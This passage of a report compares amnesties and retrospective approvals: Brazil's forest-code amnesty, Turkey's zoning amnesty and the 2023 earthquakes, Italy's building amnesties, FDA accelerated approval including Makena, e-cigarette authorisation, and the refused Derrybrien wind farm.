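| Owners | Before 2012 | After 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the old law | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Received the amnesty | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 |

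Clearing rose in both groups, perhaps because beef prices went up. If prices affected both groups equally, the clearing rate among law-abiding owners would have risen from 0.5% to 0.7% without the amnesty. It rose to 1.2%, so the estimated effect of the amnesty is the other 0.5 percentage points.

In the real data, Sant'Anna and Costa found that the rate of forest loss was 0.457 percentage points higher than it would have been without the revision, or about 4.6 extra hectares for every 1,000. They calculate that this came to nearly 1 million hectares between 2012 and 2017, and that the carbon emissions alone cost US$2.4 billion. An observer interviewed by The Brazilian Report (2022) said people at the time generally felt that they would no longer need to comply with the law.

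### Other explanations for the extra clearing

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the amnesty. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the amnesty. Wallmann ran this test on the same property records and found that they had not. From 2006 to 2008, the law-abiding properties lost less forest to pasture and crops than the others did.

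Part of this gap arises because Wallmann counted a property as law-abiding if forest covered at least 80% of it in 2008, which tended to exclude properties that had just cleared a lot of land. After 2008 the two groups cleared land at similar rates, and after 2012 the law-abiding group cleared it faster. The amnesty could explain this change, but Wallmann concluded that the data could not confirm that it did.

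*Bailing out environmental liabilities* (Sant'Anna and Costa 2019), an earlier version of the main study, used data from 2009 onward. Starting in 2009 avoids the years that the definition distorts most, but leaves only three years before the revision in which to compare the groups.

The law-abiding owners also had more forest left, so if clearing became easier or more profitable for everyone after 2012, they had more land to clear. According to VoxDev, Burgess and colleagues (2023) found that the gradual dismantling of environmental regulation and enforcement led to the rise in Amazon deforestation in the 2010s. Some of the extra clearing may therefore reflect a lower general risk of punishment rather than the hope of another amnesty.

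The revised code also relaxed some permanent rules. For example, owners in the Amazon could now count protected strips along rivers towards the 80%, so some who had obeyed the law could legally clear land they previously had to keep. However, Sant'Anna and Costa's 2019 paper found that owners behaved as if the law were not binding, which suggests that newly legal clearing was not the whole explanation.

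The amnesty may also have changed how much land the forgiven owners, who serve as the comparison group, cleared. If they cleared less because they had just given officials a map of their property, the gap between the groups would widen even if law-abiding owners cleared no more than before. If the forgiven owners also expected another amnesty and cleared more, the comparison would understate the effect.

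The estimate of the extra loss changed considerably between versions of the study. *Don't fight the law, change it* (Sant'anna and Costa 2019), a conference paper, put it at 420,000 hectares. The 2019 working paper put it at 533,000, and the journal article at nearly 1 million. All three value the carbon at roughly US$2,400 per hectare, so the estimated cost rose almost entirely because the estimated area did. The finding that law-abiding owners cleared more is therefore more reliable than any particular total.

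More recent work tests whether signals of leniency can have an effect of their own. Sant'Anna, Bragança and colleagues (2026) compared public land in the Amazon with private land after 2019, when the president's statements and policies repeatedly favoured people who seize public land. They attributed more than 190,000 hectares of forest loss to these incentives. Here too, the signals came with policies, so the effect of expecting forgiveness is hard to isolate.

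### Turkey's certificates and the 2023 earthquakes

Turkey has passed 14 amnesty laws for unauthorised housing since 1948, according to *Unconditional authorization* (Aksoy Khurami, 2024). The latest, known as the zoning peace, took effect in May 2018, shortly before a general election. It covered buildings constructed before 31 December 2017 without a licence or in breach of one, according to *Zoning Peace* (Esin, 2018), a law firm's summary.

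Owners reported their own violations, paid a fee and received a building registration certificate. The certificate cancelled any demolition order or fine for the violation, according to a 2023 London School of Economics (LSE) blog post. The government extended the application deadline, citing "the intense demand of the citizens". About 10 million applications brought in 17 billion lira.

Owners did not have to prove that their buildings could withstand an earthquake. Mondaq's *Recent developments on zoning peace* notes that critics objected at the time because the regulation made earthquake resistance the owner's responsibility. A building that broke the earthquake rules could therefore stay up once its owner had paid.

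On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck southern Turkey and killed about 50,000 people there. According to official figures, they destroyed or heavily damaged more than 200,000 buildings. Four days after the earthquakes, Buğra Gökçe, a senior official in Istanbul's city government, said that Turkey's government had issued 3.152 million amnesty certificates nationwide, about 294,000 of them in the ten provinces the earthquakes hit (Duvar English, *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral*, 2023).

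These totals don't show how many of the ruined buildings had certificates, and no published study appears to have matched certificates to ruined buildings one by one. Outside researchers could not easily do so because, Aksoy Khurami writes, the government has not disclosed where the approved buildings are or whether they meet building standards. The study estimated their locations from more than 700,000 phone calls about the amnesty to a ministry support centre. It found concentrations of unauthorised housing in some large cities, including areas prone to earthquakes. But calls are a rough guide, since someone may ask about an amnesty without applying.

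Even a full list of certificates would not show how many deaths the amnesty caused. If certified buildings collapsed more often than others of the same age and height on similar ground, this might only mean that unlicensed buildings are weaker. The amnesty made a difference to a building only if the authorities would otherwise have demolished it or made the owner strengthen it, and in many cases they might have done neither. The shaking in some places also exceeded the building code's design level, so some buildings might have failed even if they had followed the code. But a count of certified buildings would miss any that people put up illegally because they expected an amnesty and then never registered.

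*Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, a study of local politics, comes closer to measuring the effect of enforcement. It compares neighbourhoods on either side of municipal boundaries in the earthquake region. Neighbourhoods in municipalities that the same party had governed for more than 25 years suffered about 20% less destruction than those across the boundary where power was contested. The author argues that politicians who face close elections have more reason to let voters ignore safety rules.

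This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that neighbourhoods just across a boundary from each other are otherwise alike. That is plausible for the strength of the shaking, but less certain for incomes or the age of the buildings. The result concerns decades of local decisions about what to allow. It does not estimate the amnesty's effect, because the 2018 law applied on both sides of every boundary.

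In March 2023 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had praised the amnesty in 2019, told a broadcaster that Turkey could no longer think about passing such laws, according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*. Builders may not believe him, because parliament has often passed them before.

### Italy's three amnesties and their backlog

Italy offered building amnesties in 1985, 1994 and 2003. *A black mark remains on condemned buildings* (Latour, 2026) reports a 2026 Constitutional Court ruling that such an amnesty is an exceptional, one-off measure that does not erase the original illegality. Owners of buildings covered by an amnesty may maintain and renovate them but cannot use rules that let other owners add space.

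Politicians have treated amnesties as less exceptional than that. During the debate on the 2026 budget, senators from the prime minister's party proposed reopening the 2003 amnesty, mainly to benefit Campania, the region around Naples (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Manoeuvre, the majority reopens the 2003 building amnesty*). Another amendment would have covered violations nationwide up to September 2025. Parliament rejected the reopening before Christmas, but members of the governing parties then proposed it again in a bill on building rules, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The majority proposes (again) the reopening of the 2003 amnesty*.

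Figures from Cresme, an Italian research institute for the building industry, suggest that Italy's 1994 amnesty encouraged illegal building and that later demolitions discouraged it. Agnew, in *Planning amnesty may encourage yet more illegal buildings*, reports that the number of illegal buildings rose 43%, from 58,000 in 1993 to 83,000 in 1994. It had fallen to 28,000 by 2001, after the authorities demolished some notorious examples. But this evidence rests on the timing of changes in national totals, with no comparison group, and the number could have changed for other reasons, such as house prices.

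Biffi, Dodaro and colleagues (2018), in *Abbati l'abuso*, a report by the environmental group Legambiente, go further and claim that each of the three amnesties set off a new wave of illegal building. They add that an economic crisis and a saturated housing market probably made illegal houses less appealing later. Official figures they cite show the national rate of illegal building rising from 11.9% in 2005 to 19.4% in 2017, although there was no new amnesty in that period. This rate can rise even when illegal building declines, if legal building declines faster.

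Little research could separate these causes. Germani, Castaldo and Ker note in *Does income inequality affect illegal construction in Italy?* that the subject has received little attention. Their regional data begin in 2004, the year after the last amnesty became law, so they can't be used to compare illegal building before and after it. Italy therefore has no counterpart to the Brazilian estimate.

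Italy has a longstanding backlog of undecided amnesty applications. *Towards the building amnesty* (D'Ambrosio) reports that in Lazio, the region around Rome, 623,849 of 1,620,749 applications were still waiting almost 40 years after the first amnesty. Deciding them would bring in about €3.6 billion in unpaid charges. In 2012, Rome still had 130,000 applications from the 1985 amnesty. Blitz Quotidiano reported that a contractor that was supposed to close 40,000 files a year processed only 8,000 in the first four months of that year. Bologna had cleared its entire backlog, so the delay was not inevitable.

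The building normally stays where it is until officials decide the application, and it may stay even after a refusal. The Sicilian town of Licata received 10,500 applications and refused nearly all of them, so the law requires the owners to demolish the buildings. But Biffi and colleagues found that Italian municipalities rarely enforce demolition orders. In the 1,804 municipalities that answered their survey, officials had issued 71,450 orders since 2004, and 14,018 (19.6%) had led to a demolition. In Campania the figure was 3%. Fewer than a quarter of Italy's municipalities replied, and those with the worst records may have been less willing to do so.

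Biffi and colleagues blame politics for much of this, since demolishing homes is unpopular and mayors need votes. They want to give responsibility for demolitions to prefects, officials appointed by the national government. They also warn that an amnesty does not make a building safe. As in Turkey, owners vouched for their own structures, and no public body checked the construction.

### When forgiveness does less harm

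Tax amnesties let people settle unpaid taxes on easier terms, and economists have studied them for longer than they have studied building amnesties. Alm and Beck (1990) and Baer and Le Borgne (2008), among others, concluded that an amnesty on its own tends to make people less willing to pay. Participants may go back to evading tax, and others may take the offer as a sign that the authorities are weak. Stricter enforcement alongside the amnesty can counteract this. Luitel and Sobel (2007) stressed that governments also have to stop people from expecting another amnesty.

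An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose someone owes €1,000 in tax. If they don't pay, there is a 30% chance that inspectors will catch them and make them pay €4,000, so evasion costs €1,200 on average, more than the tax. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the government will first announce an amnesty that settles the debt for €200. The average cost of evasion falls to €700 (half of €200 plus half of €1,200), less than the tax. If the government doubles the chance of being caught to 60%, the average cost rises to €1,300, and paying the tax is cheaper again.

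Turkey and Italy repeated their amnesties so often that people had reason to expect another, and Italy's low demolition rate suggests that it did not enforce its rules strictly. Strict enforcement is harder to promise for buildings than for tax debts, because demolition may leave a family without a home.

Enforcement appears to change behaviour when it happens. *From Deforestation to Reforestation* (Vieira, 2023) found that environmental penalties in the Brazilian Amazon reduced clearing by 48% on the farms that received them and by 21% on neighbouring farms. The neighbours had not been penalised themselves, so they were probably responding to what they saw happen next door. In Italy, Biffi and colleagues report that for every illegal building the authorities demolish, owners on average demolish another themselves.

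Governments offer amnesties partly to raise money, although the revenue can fall short of expectations. In 2004 the Italian government admitted that take-up of the country's third amnesty appeared to be well below its estimate, according to records of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. The government extended the deadline to secure the revenue, and opponents warned that the extra time could lead to more illegal building.

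An amnesty can also let owners invest in property that fines and sales bans had made hard to use. Wallmann found some support for this in Brazil. After 2012, owners of forgiven properties converted more of their pasture to crops than owners who had obeyed the law. This difference did not exist before 2012, whereas the difference in forest clearing did. Growing crops on existing pasture can raise output without clearing more forest. In their 2019 papers, however, Sant'Anna and Costa found no matching rise in overall farm output, and more livestock but no larger area of crops.

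The strongest argument for these amnesties is that they get owners to register, because officials cannot easily enforce rules against owners they cannot identify. Most of the deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2002 and 2009 took place on properties whose boundaries were not publicly registered. *Limits of Brazil's Forest Code as a means to end illegal deforestation* (Azevedo, Rajão and colleagues, 2017) reports that the new registry covered 3.7 million properties by August 2016. Turkey's scheme likewise gave the government a list of buildings with violations, which it could in principle use to find and strengthen the dangerous ones.

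Azevedo and colleagues studied 49,669 properties that had joined earlier state registries in Pará and Mato Grosso to see whether registration reduced clearing. In Pará, small registered properties cleared about 27% less than unregistered ones in 2008, but by 2012 the difference was only 3% and could have been due to chance. Larger properties showed no consistent pattern. Some farmers said they felt watched when they first registered, then noticed that small clearings went unpunished.

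Registration did little to restore forest either. Only 6% of the owners who had cleared too much forest reported taking the required steps to restore it or compensate for the loss, while 76% said they would do so only if fines or buyers forced them to. State officials told Azevedo and colleagues that they had ignored violations on registered properties to avoid discouraging other owners from registering.

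## Medicines and other products sold before their tests were finished

A regulator can stop the sale of a product without demolishing anything. Pharmacies send back their stock, and the company keeps its laboratories and other drugs. In the theoretical model, a trial period on the market makes sense if withdrawal is cheap enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a similar program, called accelerated approval, since 1992.

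### How accelerated approval works

A company normally has to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, which can take years. For serious illnesses that lack good treatments, the FDA can approve a drug sooner based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage on a scan, that it thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit. The FDA converts the drug to regular approval if they do, and can withdraw the approval if they don't.

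The FDA approves a drug separately for each use, or indication, such as treating melanoma. It can therefore withdraw approval for one use while the drug stays on sale for others.

The company has permission from the start, so this is not strictly retrospective approval. But when the trial ends, the FDA has to judge a product that patients already take and that already earns the company money. The FDA often has little evidence when it makes its first decision. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early trials are often small and lack a comparison group, and that the surrogate measures used for cancer drugs are only weakly or moderately associated with survival.

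### What became of the drugs

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers drugs for all diseases. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) identified 129 cancer indications approved between 2013 and 2023 and focused on the 46 approved from 2013 to 2017, which had been on the market for more than five years.

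| Accelerated approvals | Total | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2021 | about 278 | 139 (50%) | 32 (12%) | about 107 (38%) |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |

The first row includes drugs approved only months before the count, so many of its undecided cases were not late.

The FDA has converted some cancer indications to regular approval without a trial showing that patients lived longer or better. Of 46 cancer indications, 20 (43%) had shown such a benefit in confirmatory trials, AACR, the American Association for Cancer Research, reports. Another 19 did not improve survival or quality of life, and seven had no results yet, according to Maestro Database (2024). The FDA converted 29 indications, so it must have given regular approval to at least nine that had not shown the benefit.

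The FDA often accepts a surrogate measure when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues counted, 29 relied on a surrogate. For example, a drug might win accelerated approval because tumours shrank, then regular approval because they took longer to grow back. That delay may matter to patients, but it leaves open the question that the confirmatory trial was supposed to answer.

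Withdrawals have been slow. Drugs approved between 1992 and 2001 that later lost their approval had been on the market for a median of 10.4 years, and those approved in the following decade for 9.7 years. Conversions took a median of 3.2 years. More recent withdrawals look faster. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 cancer indications withdrawn by August 2025. The 23 approved on the basis of trials without a comparison group stayed on the market for an average of 5.0 years (range 1.3 to 10.1). Withdrawals may not have sped up as much as these figures suggest, because a drug approved in 2018 can't yet have spent ten years on the market.

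*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer indications that had been converted to full approval. It found that the drugs with the largest benefits tended to complete their trials first, while those with little benefit or with safety concerns at the start took longer. Companies may hurry to deliver good news, but a large benefit also shows up sooner and in fewer patients than a small one. A late trial therefore doesn't prove that the company is stalling, though the researchers advise patients and doctors to treat it as a warning sign.

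### Patients who gained from early access

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, was approved through this pathway and greatly improved patients' outcomes. Pembrolizumab, which doctors now use widely against melanoma and lung cancer, was also approved this way. Without early access to such drugs, some patients would have died before the confirmatory trials finished.

Naci and colleagues tried to estimate the total gain. They took 90 cancer indications approved between 2012 and 2020 and counted the patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, who started treatment during the early-access period. They then used trial results to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment.

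About 178,700 patients got early access to the drugs and together gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses that had not shown any survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that later lost their approval.

The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assigned it to the use that prolonged life. They also extended survival curves beyond the data. But they did not count improvements in quality of life, or any patients outside Medicare. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

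If the FDA had made every company finish its trial first, Medicare patients would have lost most of those 76,000 years, and nobody could have known beforehand which three approvals would matter most. The figures are therefore a better argument for finishing trials quickly than for ending early access, because faster results would leave the successful drugs on sale and spare patients the others.

### How Makena stayed on the market

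Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial in 463 women. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the trial found fewer births before 37 weeks but could not show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required another trial.

The results came out in October 2019 and showed that Makena had not reduced repeat premature births. In 2020 the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the part of the FDA that approves drugs, proposed withdrawing it. Covis, the drug's owner, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

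A panel of advisers voted 14 to 1 for removing Makena, but Covis still wanted some patients to have access. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Makena Saga Shows How Hard it is to Remove Unproven Drug* (2023) summarises the arguments of Covis's lawyers that the results were inconclusive, that more studies were needed, and that Makena was better than nothing because no other drug existed. The FDA official who presided over the hearing then wrote a report, and both sides had until 6 March 2023 to respond.

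That month Covis offered to withdraw Makena after a transition period in which women could finish their 21-week course and the company could use up its stock. The drug centre refused and asked for a final decision (Healio, 2023). On 6 April the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist cancelled the approval of Makena and its generic copies, effective the same day.

Removing Makena took about three and a half years from the negative result. The drug centre that had approved it proposed removal within about a year, rather than defending its earlier decision as the officials in Barry Staw's escalation experiment might have done. Most of the delay came afterwards, from the hearing and the arguments around it, and Makena remained approved throughout. As with the Dakota Access Pipeline, the slow procedure benefited those who wanted the product to stay.

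The company's argument that no alternative existed would have been a good reason to keep a drug that probably worked, but it is a much weaker reason to keep one that failed its confirmatory trial. The case for a transition period is weaker too. Stopping an effective treatment partway can hurt patients, so they need time to finish it, but that reason doesn't apply to a treatment that isn't helping them.

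### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or start within a set time afterwards. Congress also simplified the process for withdrawing approval when a company fails to meet its commitments. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the agency could now withdraw such approvals "more quickly".

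The timing of the trial matters partly because it affects recruitment. Before a drug is on sale, joining a trial may be a patient's only way to get it. Afterwards, a patient can get it from a doctor and has less reason to risk receiving a placebo. A company that already sells the drug also has less to gain from the trial and more to lose.

The FDA had already said in 2014 guidance that it expected companies either to have started the trial by the time of approval or to have agreed on its final design. The law lets the agency require this but doesn't oblige it to.

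Starting the confirmatory trial early may help. In 2022, FDA cancer specialists reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that both conversions and withdrawals had come sooner when the trial was already running at the time of approval. However, companies with more promising drugs may also start their trials earlier, which could explain some of the difference.

It is too soon to measure the law's effect. Drugs approved since it passed have been on sale for less than four years, and withdrawal has usually taken longer than that. In August 2025, 18 of the 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation were past their trial deadlines. This suggests that trials still run late, but companies agreed to many of those deadlines under the old rules.

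### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can also put pressure on reviewers. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the FDA has aimed to decide most applications within a fixed period. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time.

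The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The first estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because such withdrawals are rare.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a fuller study that Carpenter published with another team in 2012, again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then have more safety problems later. It also found signs that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

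Haste is a plausible explanation, though not the only one. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably at least as difficult. A company's launch date could have a similar effect on the people who test an AI model.

Deadlines may do more good than harm, even if they cause some mistakes. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

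### E-cigarettes that came before the rule

Electronic cigarettes are closer to a kitchen built before the council is asked for permission, except that the first sellers did not need permission. A 2009 law requires the FDA to authorise any new tobacco product before it goes on sale. The maker must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA must weigh the chance that smokers will switch to it from cigarettes against the chance that non-smokers will take it up. But the law did not cover e-cigarettes until the FDA extended it to them in August 2016, when they were already on sale across the country.

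The FDA did not want to ban them all overnight, so it grandfathered them temporarily. Makers of existing products had about two years to apply and could then keep selling for another year while the FDA considered the application. In 2017 the agency postponed the deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as a review lasted. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with other health groups, a federal court struck down the extension in 2019. The court set a new deadline of 9 September 2020 and limited the grace period to one year.

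In March 2019 the head of the FDA described an "epidemic-level rise" in young people's use of e-cigarettes. The health groups partly blame the extension. But under the original timetable, makers had until November 2018 to apply, and those that did could have kept selling until late 2019. Most of the rise therefore happened while the products would have been on sale anyway, so the original grace period is at least as much to blame as the extension.

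Makers applied for permission to sell nearly 26 million products, about 6.7 million of them by the 2020 deadline. By March 2023, the FDA had decided on more than 99% of them and authorised 23 (FDA, 2023). By June 2026, it had authorised 45.

These figures contradict the idea that reviewers seldom refuse what already exists, but they exaggerate how strict the FDA was. This is because one submission can cover a great many products, and the agency turned away many applications for lacking basic information, such as a list of ingredients. It also refused flavoured products after scientific review, usually because the makers had not shown that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh their appeal to young people. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld much of this approach, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025).

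The FDA's refusals to authorise e-cigarettes, like Italy's demolition orders, often go unenforced. *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026), from GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, reported in March that shops sold more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette, of which the FDA had authorised 39. The total doesn't show how many refused products stayed on sale, because it includes products from sellers who entered the market later. Federal agencies have made some large seizures, including 3 million products from China in October 2024.

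Partial enforcement also had side effects. In 2020 the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges, which were then the most popular type among teenagers. High school students' use of flavoured disposable e-cigarettes rose tenfold.

Juul is one of the largest e-cigarette brands, with 19.7% of tracked sales according to *Cross-sectional comparison of sociodemographic and tobacco use characteristics of U.S. adults*. The FDA rejected its products in June 2022. Juul, a well-resourced company, appealed and kept selling, and by July 2025 the FDA had authorised it. The reversal could reflect better evidence, so it does not show that the FDA gave way.

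Congress was stricter about products with synthetic nicotine, which their makers said fell outside the law. In 2022 it brought them under the same rules and gave makers 30 days to apply for authorisation. After another 60 days, selling the products without authorisation was illegal, even if the application was still pending. The FDA could not extend this deadline, but Congress did not provide more inspectors.

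In May 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches sold without authorisation. Its *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) states that these products remain illegal, but that the agency will generally not pursue those whose applications have passed an initial check for completeness. It will publish a list of them. For flavoured e-cigarettes, the FDA must also have found that the application includes the data needed for a full review. The agency explains that it cannot act against every illegal product and wants to concentrate on those that don't meet these conditions. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some of the officials who enforce the rules learned of the policy the night before it came out.

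The health groups sued in July. They argue that the policy moves review from before sale to after it and, unlike the first grace period, lets new products onto the market. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports complaints from subsidiaries of two large tobacco companies that reviews take years while illegal Chinese products flood the market. If they are right, waiting for permission mainly penalises companies that obey the law. The FDA has tried to speed up, and *CTP Acting Director Statement* (Koplow, 2026) reports that its tobacco centre cut the backlog by about 70% in 2025.

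The FDA's refusals are in doubt again. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the agency had in effect adopted a rule against flavoured products without consulting the public, and told it to reconsider or to adopt the rule properly, according to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA’s E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). Meanwhile, companies have begun to rely on the new policy. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquid, has asked to defend the policy in court because overturning it could push the company's products off the shelves.

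## Case histories of projects stopped or removed after they were built

Refusing to approve something that already exists often changes little, as with the illegal houses in Italy and many of the e-cigarettes in American shops. The Derrybrien wind farm in the west of Ireland is an exception. Its turbines had been running for about sixteen years when the national planning board refused to approve them, and the owner switched them off within two weeks. The shutdown took two rulings by the European Union's highest court and more than €17 million in fines.

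### The landslide at Derrybrien

In 2003 Gort Windfarms, a subsidiary of the state-controlled power company ESB, was building 70 turbines on peat-covered mountains in County Galway. That October, part of the hillside gave way during excavation. According to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines*, the slide disturbed 450,000 tonnes of peat and carried 250,000 tonnes of material downhill. Fisheries officials said about 50,000 fish died along 18 kilometres of river. The company still finished the wind farm, which started operating in 2006.

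A European directive of 1985 required member states to assess projects like this before permitting them. According to Mc Bride's *Inspector's Addendum Report*, the owner maintains that it followed the rules because its planning applications included environmental statements that met the Irish requirements of the time and satisfied the authorities. But in July 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Ireland had broken the directive. It found the statements deficient, notably because they had not examined whether the soil was stable.

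The Court also condemned how Ireland handled late applications in general. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* explains that Irish law let owners routinely use a procedure called retention permission to legalise projects that had skipped an assessment. EU law allows this only in exceptional cases. Ireland responded by creating a narrower form of retrospective approval, called substitute consent, but nobody used it for Derrybrien.

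### Why nothing moved for a decade

Gort Windfarms had little reason to apply for substitute consent, because an application could only put its legal position at risk. It already had permits, and the deadline for challenging them in the Irish courts had passed. The council had taken no enforcement action, and the courts had dismissed a request for an order against the wind farm.

The council could have directed the company to apply, but did not. The government told the Court of Justice that this decision was the council's. It also said it could not make the company apply, even though the state controlled the company's parent.

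The 2008 ruling set no penalty for delay. The Court normally imposes no fine when it first finds that a country has broken EU law. The European Commission has to bring a second case to get one, and it waited more than nine years to do so. The turbines kept running during that time, and everyone who could have started the review could leave it to someone else.

In its second ruling, on 12 November 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Ireland to pay €5 million at once, plus €15,000 for every day until it complied, or about €5.5 million a year. The Court rejected each of Ireland's excuses, according to its press release, *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019). It held that Ireland could not rely on the limits of a procedure it had created to obey the first ruling, and that the expired deadlines did not make the permits lawful. It also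 held that the directive bound the wind farm's operator, because the state controlled that operator.

The council directed Gort Windfarms to apply in mid-2020, and the company did so that August, about nine months after the ruling. The daily fine is an obvious explanation for this speed, but the Court had also settled who was responsible, and either might have been enough. The state, not the company, paid the fine, so any pressure on the company came through the government and the council.

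### A refusal against the inspector's advice

The application went to An Bord Pleanála, the national planning board. A December 2020 law, described in a minister's answer to parliament (Oireachtas, 2021), required the board to invite the company to show that exceptional circumstances justified approval. The criteria included whether the owner could reasonably have believed the project was lawful, whether the damage could be repaired, and whether approval would help the owner get round EU law.

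The company replied that it had acted in good faith. Ireland had argued in the first EU case that the wind farm needed no new application. The company also said it had largely repaired the landslide damage and could deal with the remaining effects. Local objectors answered that the owner had known since the EU rulings that the project was unlawful.

The European Commission had meanwhile hired the consultancy Arcadis to check the company's late assessment. Arcadis found the noise study solid, and the overall method seemed comprehensive to it. But it thought the conclusions about human health did not adequately reflect the risk of further slides, and that the company had not considered changing the layout to reduce the harm. Arcadis also found, Galway Bay FM reported, that nobody had properly checked the stability of the land since 2005. Local people had also stopped cutting turf for their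 winter fuel because of a recent sign warning of unstable peat.

The consultants at Arcadis pointed out that the company had not adequately described several of the animal species on the site, and they suggested ways to reconstruct what had lived there originally. Many late assessments have this weakness. Without a record of a site's original condition, a late reviewer cannot tell how much the project has changed it.

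The board refused approval on 4 February 2022, although its own inspector had recommended granting it and the county council had no objection. The board called the effects on the environment "clear, profound and unacceptable" and decided that the company's later repairs did not make the landslide's effects acceptable.

The Court had said that EU law requires a late assessment to cover a project's effects since completion as well as its future ones, and the board also counted the landslide, which happened during construction. The careful reviewer of the factory by the river would have counted the landslide only as a sign of what might happen next, because closing the wind farm could not bring back the fish. There is a case for counting past damage, because a builder who expects late reviewers to ignore it has less reason to prevent it. But because the board counted it, the refusal doesn't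 show that the wind farm would have done more harm running than closed.

Closing the wind farm also removed 59.5 megawatts of capacity, about 1% of the wind power installed on the island of Ireland. Wind turbines usually last 20 to 25 years, so these had perhaps five to ten years left. Closing them in 2008 would have brought more benefit but also lost more wind power.

A refusal made the wind farm an unauthorised development under Irish law, and any enforcement notice would have to require the activity to stop. ESB paused the turbines on 15 February, according to another ministerial answer in Oireachtas (2022). On 16 March ESB (2022) announced that it would decommission all 70.

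The board's refusal ended the fines before anyone had removed a turbine. *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*, from the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage, reports that the Commission accepted the refusal as full compliance and counted the daily fine only up to 4 February. With the lump sum, the fines totalled about €17.2 million. They pushed Ireland to make a decision but not to refuse approval, because the Court had demanded an assessment, not a closure, and a properly reasoned approval would presumably have ended the fines as well.

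### What remains in the peat

The council did not serve an enforcement notice until August 2024, two and a half years after the refusal. In July 2025, according to the public broadcaster RTÉ, the company filed two applications, one to remove the turbines, masts, electrical plant and overhead lines, and the other to leave the structures in the ground where they were.

The second is an application for substitute consent, the same kind of retrospective approval that the board had refused for the whole wind farm. It covers everything at or below ground level on the 458-hectare site. There may be good reason to grant it, because digging foundations out of unstable peat could disturb the hillside again. Arcadis had criticised the earlier assessment for its limited consideration of other ways to decommission the site.

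The planning board, now called An Coimisiún Pleanála, was due to decide by 28 January 2026. Its *Case reference* page still showed no decision on 23 May. If the board approves the application, only the visible part will be removed, a result similar to under-enforcement in England.

### Shoreham, finished and never used

The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham nuclear power station, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, in 1984. The plant cost more than $5 billion, against an original estimate of less than $100 million, and never ran commercially.

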